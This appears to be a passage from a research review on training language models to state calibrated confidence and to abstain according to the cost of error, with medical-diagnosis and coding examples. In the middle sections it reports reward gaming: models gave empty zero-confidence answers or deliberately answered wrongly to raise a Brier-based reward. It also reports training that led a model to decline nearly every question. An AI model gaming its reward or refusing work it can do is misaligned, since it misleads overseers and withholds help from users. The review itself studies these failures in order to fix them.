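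A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same medical questions, one with ratings from people who know the eventual diagnosis and the other with ratings from people who don't. If raters' preferences cause empty hedging, the copies should differ in how often they give a probability or a recommendation.

### Is a trained "I'm not sure" sincere?

Claude models often describe themselves as uncertain whether they are conscious. Training may have rewarded this kind of answer or penalized confident ones. Or Claude may have learned the reasons for doubt from its training and found them convincing. The transcripts could look the same in both cases.

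Anthropic's statements give some support to the first explanation. Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare there, said in an interview that the company wanted Claude's answers to reflect the company's own uncertainty, as well as any independent perspective Claude might have. In its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic traced some of these hedges to training data about Claude's character, particularly data about its uncertainty over its own experience. It called the hedging excessive and sometimes "overly performative".

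In 2025, OpenAI openly prescribed a similar answer. Its sample reply to "Are you conscious?" included the words "I'm quite uncertain", and OpenAI counted a flat yes or no as a violation. It called this a practical default that it believed reflected the scientific consensus.

A hedge learned from training data can still be sincere, just as a medical student can sincerely believe that pain in the lower right abdomen suggests appendicitis after learning it from a textbook. Whether the expressed doubt responds to reasons matters more than where the hedge came from. If a model says "I'm not sure" equally often when the evidence is balanced and when it is one-sided, the phrase is just a habit of speech.

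Researchers can test this for a diagnosis. The doubt should make the model more willing to order a scan, and it should shrink if the scan shows a healthy appendix. Researchers can also check, as Yamin and colleagues did, whether the model's decisions reveal more than its stated doubt. The dispute about consciousness is much harder to settle because there is no agreed outcome to compare the answers with.

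A doctor can use a model's trained expressions of doubt if they reliably follow the evidence, whatever process in the model produces them. But on unfamiliar cases, a model that learned to express doubt as part of its character may do so when the evidence is clear, or fail to when the evidence conflicts in a way its training never covered.

### How often a deployed agent asks

In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude also asked more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%.

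Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But complex tasks also contain more decisions, so the rate could rise even if the agent were no better at recognizing when it was unsure. An agent with a fixed 2% chance of asking at each decision would ask at least once in 7.8% of turns with four decisions and in 16.6% of turns with nine.

Claude also sorted a sample of its own stops by their cause. These were the most common.

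| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the stops in the 21% category clearly resemble an agent's attempt to tell cause A from cause B. Most of the other stops concern what the user wants or allows. The categories are rough, though, since a choice between approaches may depend on which cause is more likely.

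Users' interruptions suggest that Claude sometimes failed to ask when it should have. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns and new users in about 5%, but new users were more likely to approve each action in advance, so they had less need to interrupt.

Asking rarely may still be right when mistakes are easy to undo. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Here too, Claude judged whether the actions were irreversible, and Anthropic often couldn't see what happened after an action.

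These figures date from late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. To check this, researchers would need tasks where they know whether the agent needs to ask a question. They could then count the necessary questions it failed to ask and the unnecessary ones it asked, much as *RefusalBench* does for refusals.

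## Can a model be trained to give several answers with accurate probabilities?

A reward based only on whether the answer is right treats a 60% guess at appendicitis the same as a certainty, so a developer who wants the model to report the 60% has to reward it for doing so. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) does this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and ends with a confidence between 0 and 1. It earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between its confidence and that result. This squared difference is the Brier score for one forecast.

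Suppose an answer has a true chance *p* of being right and the model states a confidence *q*. The average reward is

*p* − [(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating the true probability, which earns it *p*² on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing its most likely answer. The table shows this for a patient with a 60% chance of appendicitis and a 40% chance of a kidney stone.

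| Answer and stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Appendicitis, 100% | 0.20 |
| Appendicitis, 60% | 0.36 |
| Kidney stone, 40% | 0.16 |
| Something the model knows is wrong, 0% | 0 |

RLCR therefore still trains the model to name one diagnosis, but the doctor also hears the 60%.

### Rewards that a model can game

A wrong answer given with zero confidence gets a perfect Brier score. When Damani and colleagues rewarded a model for its Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

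Adding a reward for right answers doesn't always prevent this. If the Brier penalty has weight *k*, an honest answer earns on average

*p* − *k* *p*(1 − *p*).

With a weight of 1 this is *p*², as before. With a weight of 2 it is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%, so the model gets a higher reward by deliberately answering such questions wrongly. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that the penalty is safe only up to a weight of 1. They also removed some of the paragraphs from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and trained Qwen2.5-3B on it with various rewards. The table shows the model's accuracy.

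| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier penalty, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With Brier penalty, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With logarithmic penalty, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With a weight of 2, the model lost about 15% of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, which is consistent with it giving up where it was likely to fail. The logarithmic penalty, which resembles the one in pretraining, did more damage. It makes giving up worthwhile when the chance of a right answer is below about 65%.

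Other results fit the theory less well. On one set of maths problems, a weight of 2 did almost no harm, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. On another set, the same weight reduced accuracy almost to zero at every difficulty level. There, a reward that is safe according to the theory still cut accuracy on the easiest problems from 53% to 33%. The proof identifies the best possible behaviour under a reward, but training may not produce that behaviour.

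Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The connection can be shown with a quiz in which each question has a random target *t*, weighted by 2(1 − *t*) so that low targets are more common than high ones. The model answers only if its stated confidence is above *t*, earning 1 if it is right and losing *t*/(1 − *t*) if it is wrong. Its average score is exactly the RLCR reward. Stating 60% is therefore equivalent to answering at every target below 60% and abstaining at every higher one.

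### How much RLCR improves confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, two thirds of which lacked one or both of the necessary paragraphs. They trained another copy on maths. The table compares RLCR with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

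| Test and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Maths, ordinary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Six other tests after HotpotQA training, ordinary | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Six other tests after HotpotQA training, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A model that gave every HotpotQA answer a confidence of 62% would also have almost no calibration error, so the drop from 0.37 to 0.03 is less impressive than it looks. That model's Brier score would be 0.235, and RLCR's 0.21 is only modestly better. The RLCR model did learn to tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones. It gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50%, the rate expected by chance, after ordinary training.

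Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking the ordinarily trained model to write an analysis lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The gain was smaller in Qwen3-8B, where RLCR lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Before any such training, Qwen3-8B and two other small models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to maths problems, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model produces, and it pushes the model towards or away from each confidence value in proportion to how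 often the model already gives that value. A model that gives a confidence of 40% once in a thousand answers therefore hardly learns when 40% would be right.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on maths, its calibration error fell, but it got no better at assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Its confidence mostly shifted between a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

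Their remedy is to train the model on examples before the reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem 50 times, and the target confidence for each attempt is the average of the success rate on that problem and the result of that attempt (1 or 0). If it solves a problem in 30 attempts, the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target across all 50 attempts is still 0.6. The researchers then balance the examples so that low and high confidences appear equally often, and the model learns its reasoning only from the right answers. This improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

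### Three diagnoses in one answer

The doctor can't learn from a single confidence what else the patient might have. The doctor could ask the model several times, but on unfamiliar kinds of question, a model trained with RLCR often gave incompatible answers confidences that added up to more than 1. Having the model state a full set of probabilities that adds up to 1 can help. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which this improved calibration on several sets of questions, although it made Qwen3-4B's calibration worse on olympiad maths.

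Puri and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind RLCR, trained Qwen3-8B to do it. The model considers several candidates in one chain of reasoning, then lists *K* different answers, each with a confidence. In the main experiments *K* was 3. A program marks each answer, giving *z* = 1 if it is right and 0 if not, and the reward is

(*z*₁ + … + *z*ₖ) − [(*q*₁ − *z*₁)² + … + (*q*ₖ − *z*ₖ)²]/*K*.

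The model therefore earns a point for every right answer and loses the average Brier score of its confidences. If it repeats an answer, it earns nothing. On questions with only one right answer, it also loses a separate format reward if its confidences add up to more than 1. Combining the points with the Brier penalty is safe by the test Tan and colleagues propose, because the penalty on each answer has a weight of only 1/*K*.

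In one example, a feverish, underweight patient was coughing up blood. The model reasoned that tuberculosis and pneumonia fitted best and that bronchitis was less likely. It then gave tuberculosis a probability of 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. If only tuberculosis is right, these probabilities score 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3 = 0.82. The model gave pneumonia and bronchitis equal probabilities even though its reasoning had ranked pneumonia higher.

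A doctor would probably also misread the figures. The patients come from DDXPlus, a dataset that supplies a list of plausible conditions for each one, and the reward counts every condition on the list as right. So 0.40 estimates the chance that tuberculosis is on the list, not that the patient has it. In another case, the list had nine conditions, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The model gave pulmonary embolism 0.45, pneumonia 0.35 and tuberculosis 0.20. These add up to 1, so they look like probabilities for a single diagnosis, although the reward treated them as three separate yes-or-no forecasts.

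### More coverage, and sometimes a worse first answer

The table compares this training with ordinary RLCR on diagnosis, HotpotQA questions with missing evidence, and short coding tasks. The researchers sampled the single-answer model three times so that each method produced three answers.

| Task and training | Coverage measure | First-answer accuracy | First answer's calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
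| Diagnosis, one answer | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Diagnosis, three answers | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Missing evidence, one answer | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Missing evidence, three answers | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Coding, one answer | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Coding, three answers | 1.38 | 0.48 | 0.37 |

The paper defines coverage as the share of the three answers that are right, but the coding figures must be counts out of three. The diagnosis figures are also hard to read as shares, because if the first answer is right 43% of the time and all three average 77%, the other two would have to average 94%. The gain from 0.65 to 0.77 is probably more informative than either figure alone.

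On diagnosis, the confidence in the first answer was almost perfectly calibrated but hardly informative. Its Brier score was 0.24, barely better than the score of about 0.245 from giving a confidence of 43% every time.

On questions with missing evidence, the three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time. The model still tended to make its confidences add up to 1, although the rules allowed it to leave some probability for "none of these". Puri and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration during training, much as Wang and colleagues do for single answers. The reward may be another reason. If the first answer has a 19% chance of being right and the others 4% each, stating 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 instead lowers the reward by only about 0.06 on average, while finding one more right answer adds a full point.

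The coding improvement from 27% to 48% is large, but training accounts for only part of it. An untrained model asked for three programs got the first one right 37% of the time, which is nearly halfway from 27% to 48%. Also, several correct programs for one task aren't rival hypotheses. The researchers counted programs as different if their structure differed, and in their example two of the three programs use the same method, except that one stores the numbers as text first and the other stores the lengths. Still, the trained model wrote three programs in about half as many words and symbols as the single-answer model needed, and more of them worked.

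### When a list costs decisiveness

In this experiment, training the model to give several diagnoses lowered the accuracy of its first answer from 55% to 43%. The drop seems to come largely from asking for a list. When the researchers asked the single-answer RLCR model for three diagnoses without further training, its first answer was right only 32% of the time, so multi-answer training recovered about half of the drop from 55% to 32%.

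Part of the remaining loss may come from the reward, which ignores the order of the answers. The model gets the same reward whether it lists the most likely diagnosis first or third, provided the confidences stay the same. A developer who needs a good first answer could add a small bonus for it, which would encourage the model to put its most likely answer first and still list the alternatives.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on whether the doctor can run a test before treating. Suppose, for illustration, that the coverage figures are the chance that the true diagnosis is among the three, that the right treatment is worth 1, and that the wrong one is worth 0. A doctor who must treat one condition immediately should use the single-answer model, which is worth 0.55, compared with 0.43 for the three-answer model. If a test can show which of the three conditions is present, the three-answer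 model is worth 0.77 minus the cost of the test, so it is the better choice when the test costs less than 0.22. It is also better than taking three samples from the single-answer model, which would need the same test and include the true diagnosis less often.

Treating the most likely condition and testing for several are different tasks, so a developer might reasonably train for both and let the user choose. All these models are small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A larger model might write a list without losing accuracy on its first answer, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

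### Scoring the model's own probabilities

When the possible answers are known in advance, training can use the probabilities the model assigns to them, so the model doesn't need to state its confidence. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) let a model reason about a multiple-choice question, then applied the Brier score directly to the probability it gave each option as its next word. This adjusts every option's probability at once, so training doesn't have to wait for the model to try stating an unusual confidence number.

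They compared this with ordinary right-or-wrong training of the same length in four models of 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. When each model answered the questions it was most confident about first and stopped once 20% of its answers were wrong, the new method let it answer 12.3 to 38.2 percentage points more of the questions. The researchers used the answer key to find that stopping point, so a developer who had to set it in advance might do worse. When the models had to judge whether a proposed maths answer was right, the method could improve the ranking of answers by confidence but lower accuracy on the full set.

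Gao and colleagues also warn that a model being trained to keep hypotheses open shouldn't be rewarded for its average probabilities over many attempts. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have appendicitis or a stone, and the model is certain of appendicitis in half of its attempts and certain of a stone in the other half. Its probabilities average to a perfect 50–50, so it would earn a high reward, but each doctor sees only one attempt and gets a confident diagnosis that is wrong half the time. Gao and colleagues avoid this by scoring each attempt separately.

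### Confidence in the truth or in the model's own answer

A model could score well on all these measures without learning to recognize its mistakes. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The researchers used a probe to read this prediction from the model's activations. On topics left out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence, though part of that difference may come from using a probe instead of words.

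The researchers then checked whether the prediction followed accuracy or consistency. Consistency is how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one option, whether right or wrong. If a model gives 95% to a wrong option, its consistency is high and its accuracy is at most 5%. On medical specialties left out of training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

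On arithmetic, by contrast, confidence followed accuracy (correlation 0.99) more closely than consistency (0.84). But the test was easy multiplication, and the models had trained on similar questions, namely harder multiplication and easy addition and subtraction. When models trained on arithmetic answered questions about science or medicine, confidence followed consistency again. Across all the datasets, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

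Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with nothing inside it to distinguish the two. If so, consistency is the best signal available on an unfamiliar question. This agrees with Kumaran's evidence that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit. A model unsure whether the patient with the fever has appendicitis or a kidney stone could report that uncertainty accurately. But if it had learned to mistake some unusual kidney stones for appendicitis, it would report high confidence every time.

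RLCR may do better, because the model states its confidence after reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that confidence stated before reasoning estimates whether the model can solve the question, while confidence stated afterwards estimates whether this particular answer is right, so it can reflect a shaky step in the reasoning. The models in the experiment by Yax and colleagues didn't reason in writing, and they were trained only to state a confidence, after which they could no longer answer questions. But reasoning doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake for the same reason on every attempt. The hospital would then need outcomes from similar patients to correct the model's confidence, and the arithmetic results suggest that the correction would apply only to cases close to those patients.

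## Can a model be trained to answer or decline according to the cost of error?

Even a well-calibrated model has to decide when its confidence is high enough to answer. The easiest cases are questions that nobody could answer from what the user has said. If a vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give the dog but doesn't say what it weighs, a model should ask for the weight, even if a mistake would do little harm.

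*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gathered over 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some lack a necessary fact, while others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining, and training for reasoning made abstention worse. DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, which are chat models further trained to reason in writing, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and abstained less even on maths and science. Their reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out.

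The Tülu 3 models help locate the cause, because their developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example answers and from preferences, then fell after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This fits the argument that right-or-wrong rewards teach models to guess. But on questions with a missing fact, abstention had already dropped sharply during training on example answers, perhaps because few of the examples had a missing fact.

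The benchmark counts any response with caveats as an abstention, so an empty hedge can count as one. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) also finds that noise in its labels hides differences between training methods.

Newer open models show the same pattern. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues tested reasoning models from six families on AbstentionBench and a set of maths problems with a missing number. All were worse at abstaining than at answering, and the versions without reasoning training were better at abstaining overall. The reasoning models usually identified what was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models can internally recognize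 an unsolvable problem and still fail to decline it.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then penalized four small models for continuing to reason after they had established whether a fact was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. The test questions came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of questions.

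### Stating the threshold in the prompt

For questions that have an answer, the most direct method turns the test scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed into a reward. The prompt states a threshold *t*, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B this way on maths problems, with a random threshold for each one. The model declined about equally often at every threshold, including zero, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. It should have learned to decline more often as the threshold rose.

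Their other two strategies move the decision outside the model. In one, which uses the RLCR reward, the model always answers and states its confidence, and a program withholds the answer if the confidence is below the threshold. In the other, the confidence comes from the critic, a second network that some training methods use to predict how much reward a response will earn. Because the reward here is for being right, the critic's prediction estimates the chance that the answer is correct.

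The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems. The two middle columns, calculated from the paper's figures, give the number of right answers per wrong answer, first when the model answers every problem and then averaged over all thresholds. The last column shows how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Model | Accuracy | Right per wrong, answering everything | Right per wrong, with thresholds | Right answer ranked higher |
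|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary rewards | 36.1% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B, stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.7 | 1.5 | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B, critic | 38.7% | 0.6 | 2.1 | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 2.1 | 2.6 | 71% |

Wu and colleagues emphasize that their small model gained more from the thresholds than GPT-5 did. The small model was better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, but GPT-5 still gave more right answers for each wrong one because it solved many more problems.

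The skill only partly carried over to SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The model trained to state its confidence gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 70% of the time, up from 56% before training. But it got only 5.8% of the questions right, and its Brier score was 0.341. Stating 6% confidence every time would have earned a better score of about 0.055.

### Why the model ignored the threshold

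Wu and colleagues blamed the failure on the difficulty of learning many thresholds at once. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces it to GRPO, the training procedure. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose half of the responses in a group are wrong and half abstain. A wrong answer earns −1 at a threshold of 50% and −9 at a threshold of 90%. After the subtraction and division, wrong answers score −1 and abstentions +1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so nearly all of them lost information about the penalty's size.

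He and colleagues therefore left out the division. Penalties at high thresholds then became large enough to dominate training, so the researchers multiplied every reward by (1 − *t*)^*b* and gradually raised *b* from 0 to 1. This scaling changes the size of the rewards but not the point at which answering becomes worthwhile.

As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%, averaged over eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. On competition maths, abstention rose steadily even when the researchers raised the threshold one percentage point at a time.

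They compared the method with RLCR, using a program to withhold RLCR's answers when its stated confidence was below the threshold. A right answer earned 1 − *t* and a wrong one lost *t*. On an equally weighted average of the eight tests, RLCR scored higher in the 4-billion-parameter model (0.173 against 0.153) and the new method scored higher in a 30-billion-parameter model (0.188 against 0.146). Nearly all of the new method's lead in the larger model came from two tests of factual knowledge, on which both methods scored below zero and would have done better by always abstaining.

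When the researchers kept *b* at 1 throughout, the model hardly distinguished between thresholds during training, yet its test scores were broadly similar. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the threshold.

### Training the model or training a checker

With *b* at 1, a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong answer −*t* and an abstention 0. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train Qwen3-14B on short factual questions, also without dividing by the standard deviation. They tried four variants, which differed in whether training compared four or eight responses at a time, whether each question appeared with one threshold or three, and whether the penalty matched the stated threshold or stayed fixed.

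They also trained a selector, a separately adapted copy of the model that estimates how likely the original model's answer is to be right. This estimate is calibrated on 500 other questions, and a program releases the answer only if the calibrated estimate exceeds the threshold. The table gives average scores for thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which appeared in training, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

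| Method | Score on TriviaQA | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Score on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four responses, one threshold | −0.009 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.038 |
| Eight responses, one threshold | −0.001 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.036 |
| Eight responses, three thresholds | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| The same, with a fixed penalty | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 |
| Original model's calibrated confidence | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
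| Trained selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |

The differences among the four variants changed direction between training runs, so the experiment doesn't establish that any of them is better. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of TriviaQA questions answered by only 2.0 percentage points when the penalty matched the threshold, and by 2.2 with a fixed penalty.

The reward may explain this. If a group contains only answers, raising *t* lowers all their rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the average cancels the change. The weak response also agrees with what He and colleagues saw when they kept *b* at 1. But each run used only 504 questions, compared with their 30,000, so longer training might have helped.

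On TriviaQA, the selector outperformed the original model's calibrated confidence in all three training runs. On NQ-Open, it did worse than always abstaining, perhaps partly because Terven and colleagues had calibrated it only on TriviaQA.

### Rewarding the order of the answers

A user who can tolerate errors in 5% of answers mainly needs confidence values that rank the safest answers first. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) reward this ranking in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*. During training, they pool 384 answers to 12 questions, sort them by stated confidence, and find the cut-off that accepts as many answers as possible without exceeding the tolerated error rate. A right answer earns more the further its confidence is above the cut-off, and a wrong answer earns more the further its confidence is below it. With a cut-off of 0.5, a right answer earns 0.04 if its confidence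 is 0.7 and loses 0.04 if its confidence is 0.3.

On its own, this reward would push confidence to extremes. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right, its average reward is proportional to 2*q* − 1, so the model would maximize its reward by stating 100% confidence whenever *q* is above a half. Two other rewards encourage the model to vary its confidence values. If it has to spread them out, it gets the most reward by giving the highest values to the answers most likely to be right.

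The table shows the share of questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer with at most 5% of the answers wrong.

| Trained on | Tested on | RLCR | Cross-question rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Maths | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| Maths | Other subjects | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 34.7% | 74.7% |
| HotpotQA | Other tests | 12.3% | 23.6% |

Removing either part of the reward lowered the maths figure, from 42.4% to 16.3% without the cut-off rewards and to 20.1% without the reward for spreading confidence over the whole range.

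RLCR is better than its 0.8% suggests. It used only a few round confidence values, and if more than 5% of the answers with its highest value are wrong, no cut-off can meet the 5% limit. That limit was also too strict to show much improvement in Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller model. On maths, the new rewards raised the share of questions it could answer from 0% to only 0.7% at the 5% limit, but from 0% to 37.7% at a 10% limit.

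These figures use the best cut-off for each test, found with the answer key, but a developer would have to choose the cut-off in advance. Rewarding the order of confidence scores also doesn't ensure that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct, although the full method keeps a Brier reward too. A program that calculates its threshold from the harm of a mistake would need to check the calibration first.

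### Abstaining more without following the rule

A model can abstain more often without following the threshold it is given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave factual questions to 12 versions of small open models. With a threshold of 75% in the prompt, they abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

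If a model's beliefs don't depend on the threshold, it should never decline a question at 50% and then answer it at 90%. Without the extra line, the models did this on 1% to 40% of questions. Even when the prompt gave the probability that a model's answer was right, the threshold hardly affected whether the model answered. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, used the supplied probability, but their decisions about ordinary questions barely changed with the threshold.

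Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of the correct decision at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds fixed this, and the model answered 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions answer over 90% of questions at 75%.

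The models that He and colleagues trained pass the simplest of these tests, since they abstain more as the threshold rises. But the average abstention rate can rise smoothly even if the model switches from abstaining to answering on many individual questions, and their training might be just as sensitive to wording. Both possibilities would be easy to check.

### When training silences the model

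Penalties for mistakes can also teach a model to decline everything. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. Across 500 easy questions, the median probability that the model would answer fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

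The hard questions caused the collapse. When the researchers removed only the reward signal from those questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. Because answering loses points on average, early training lowers the model's general tendency to answer, which affects easy and hard questions alike.

Recovery is then difficult because the training signal for choosing whether to answer becomes very small. If the model answers with probability *a*, the signal is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when *a* is 50% but only about 0.00001 when *a* is 0.001%. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't prevent this, because its effect shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

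In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, gave no answers for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered. By the end, its median probability of answering an easy question was back to 100%, though the mean was 65%.

Collapse was likely in these runs because the mixture of questions penalized answering and the model had to commit to answering or refusing in its first word. Che and colleagues haven't tested refusals in free text. The models that He and colleagues trained with penalties kept answering many questions, so collapse is a risk but isn't certain. A developer can detect it by tracking how often the model answers questions it is known to get right.

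Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer during training and report a confidence, and that a program apply the threshold only once the model is in use. On the same mixture, this raised the small model's accuracy from 43% to 69% and lowered its Brier score from 0.27 to 0.22. A probe read the confidence from the model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

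### Should the decision be inside or outside the model?

A fair comparison between models requires that they answer the same share of questions. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right seems more careful than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. But the second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared TruthRL, which trains a model to decide when to abstain, with a program that withheld the original model's least confident answers. TruthRL rewards right answers with 1, abstentions with 0 and wrong answers with −1. With a good measure of confidence, the two methods were equally good at choosing what to withhold. The original model would have been wrong on about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined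 and about 85% of those the program withheld. TruthRL still made fewer errors, because its training had also improved its answers.

The researchers then trained models only for accuracy and used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. At the same share of questions answered, the error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other methods that train models to abstain. The advantage over TruthRL is modest, with lower error in 17 of 27 comparisons. But the probe's threshold can be adjusted to change how many questions the model answers, whereas models trained with TruthRL answered nearly the same share even after retraining with different rewards for abstaining.

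With an outside rule, a stricter threshold also never releases more answers for a given set of answers and confidences, and nothing in the user's prompt can switch the threshold off. If the coding agent reports a 70% chance of cause A, a program can release the patch under the 67% threshold when a wrong patch would do little harm, and withhold it under the 92% threshold when a wrong patch would do a lot.

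Calibration is the weak point, because it needs labelled examples and may not carry over to new questions. Moon calibrated an outside rule on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, a different set of factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, the model answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored worse than if it had always abstained. In another experiment, the model scored below always abstaining when the rule was calibrated with 100 labelled questions, and slightly above it with 200.

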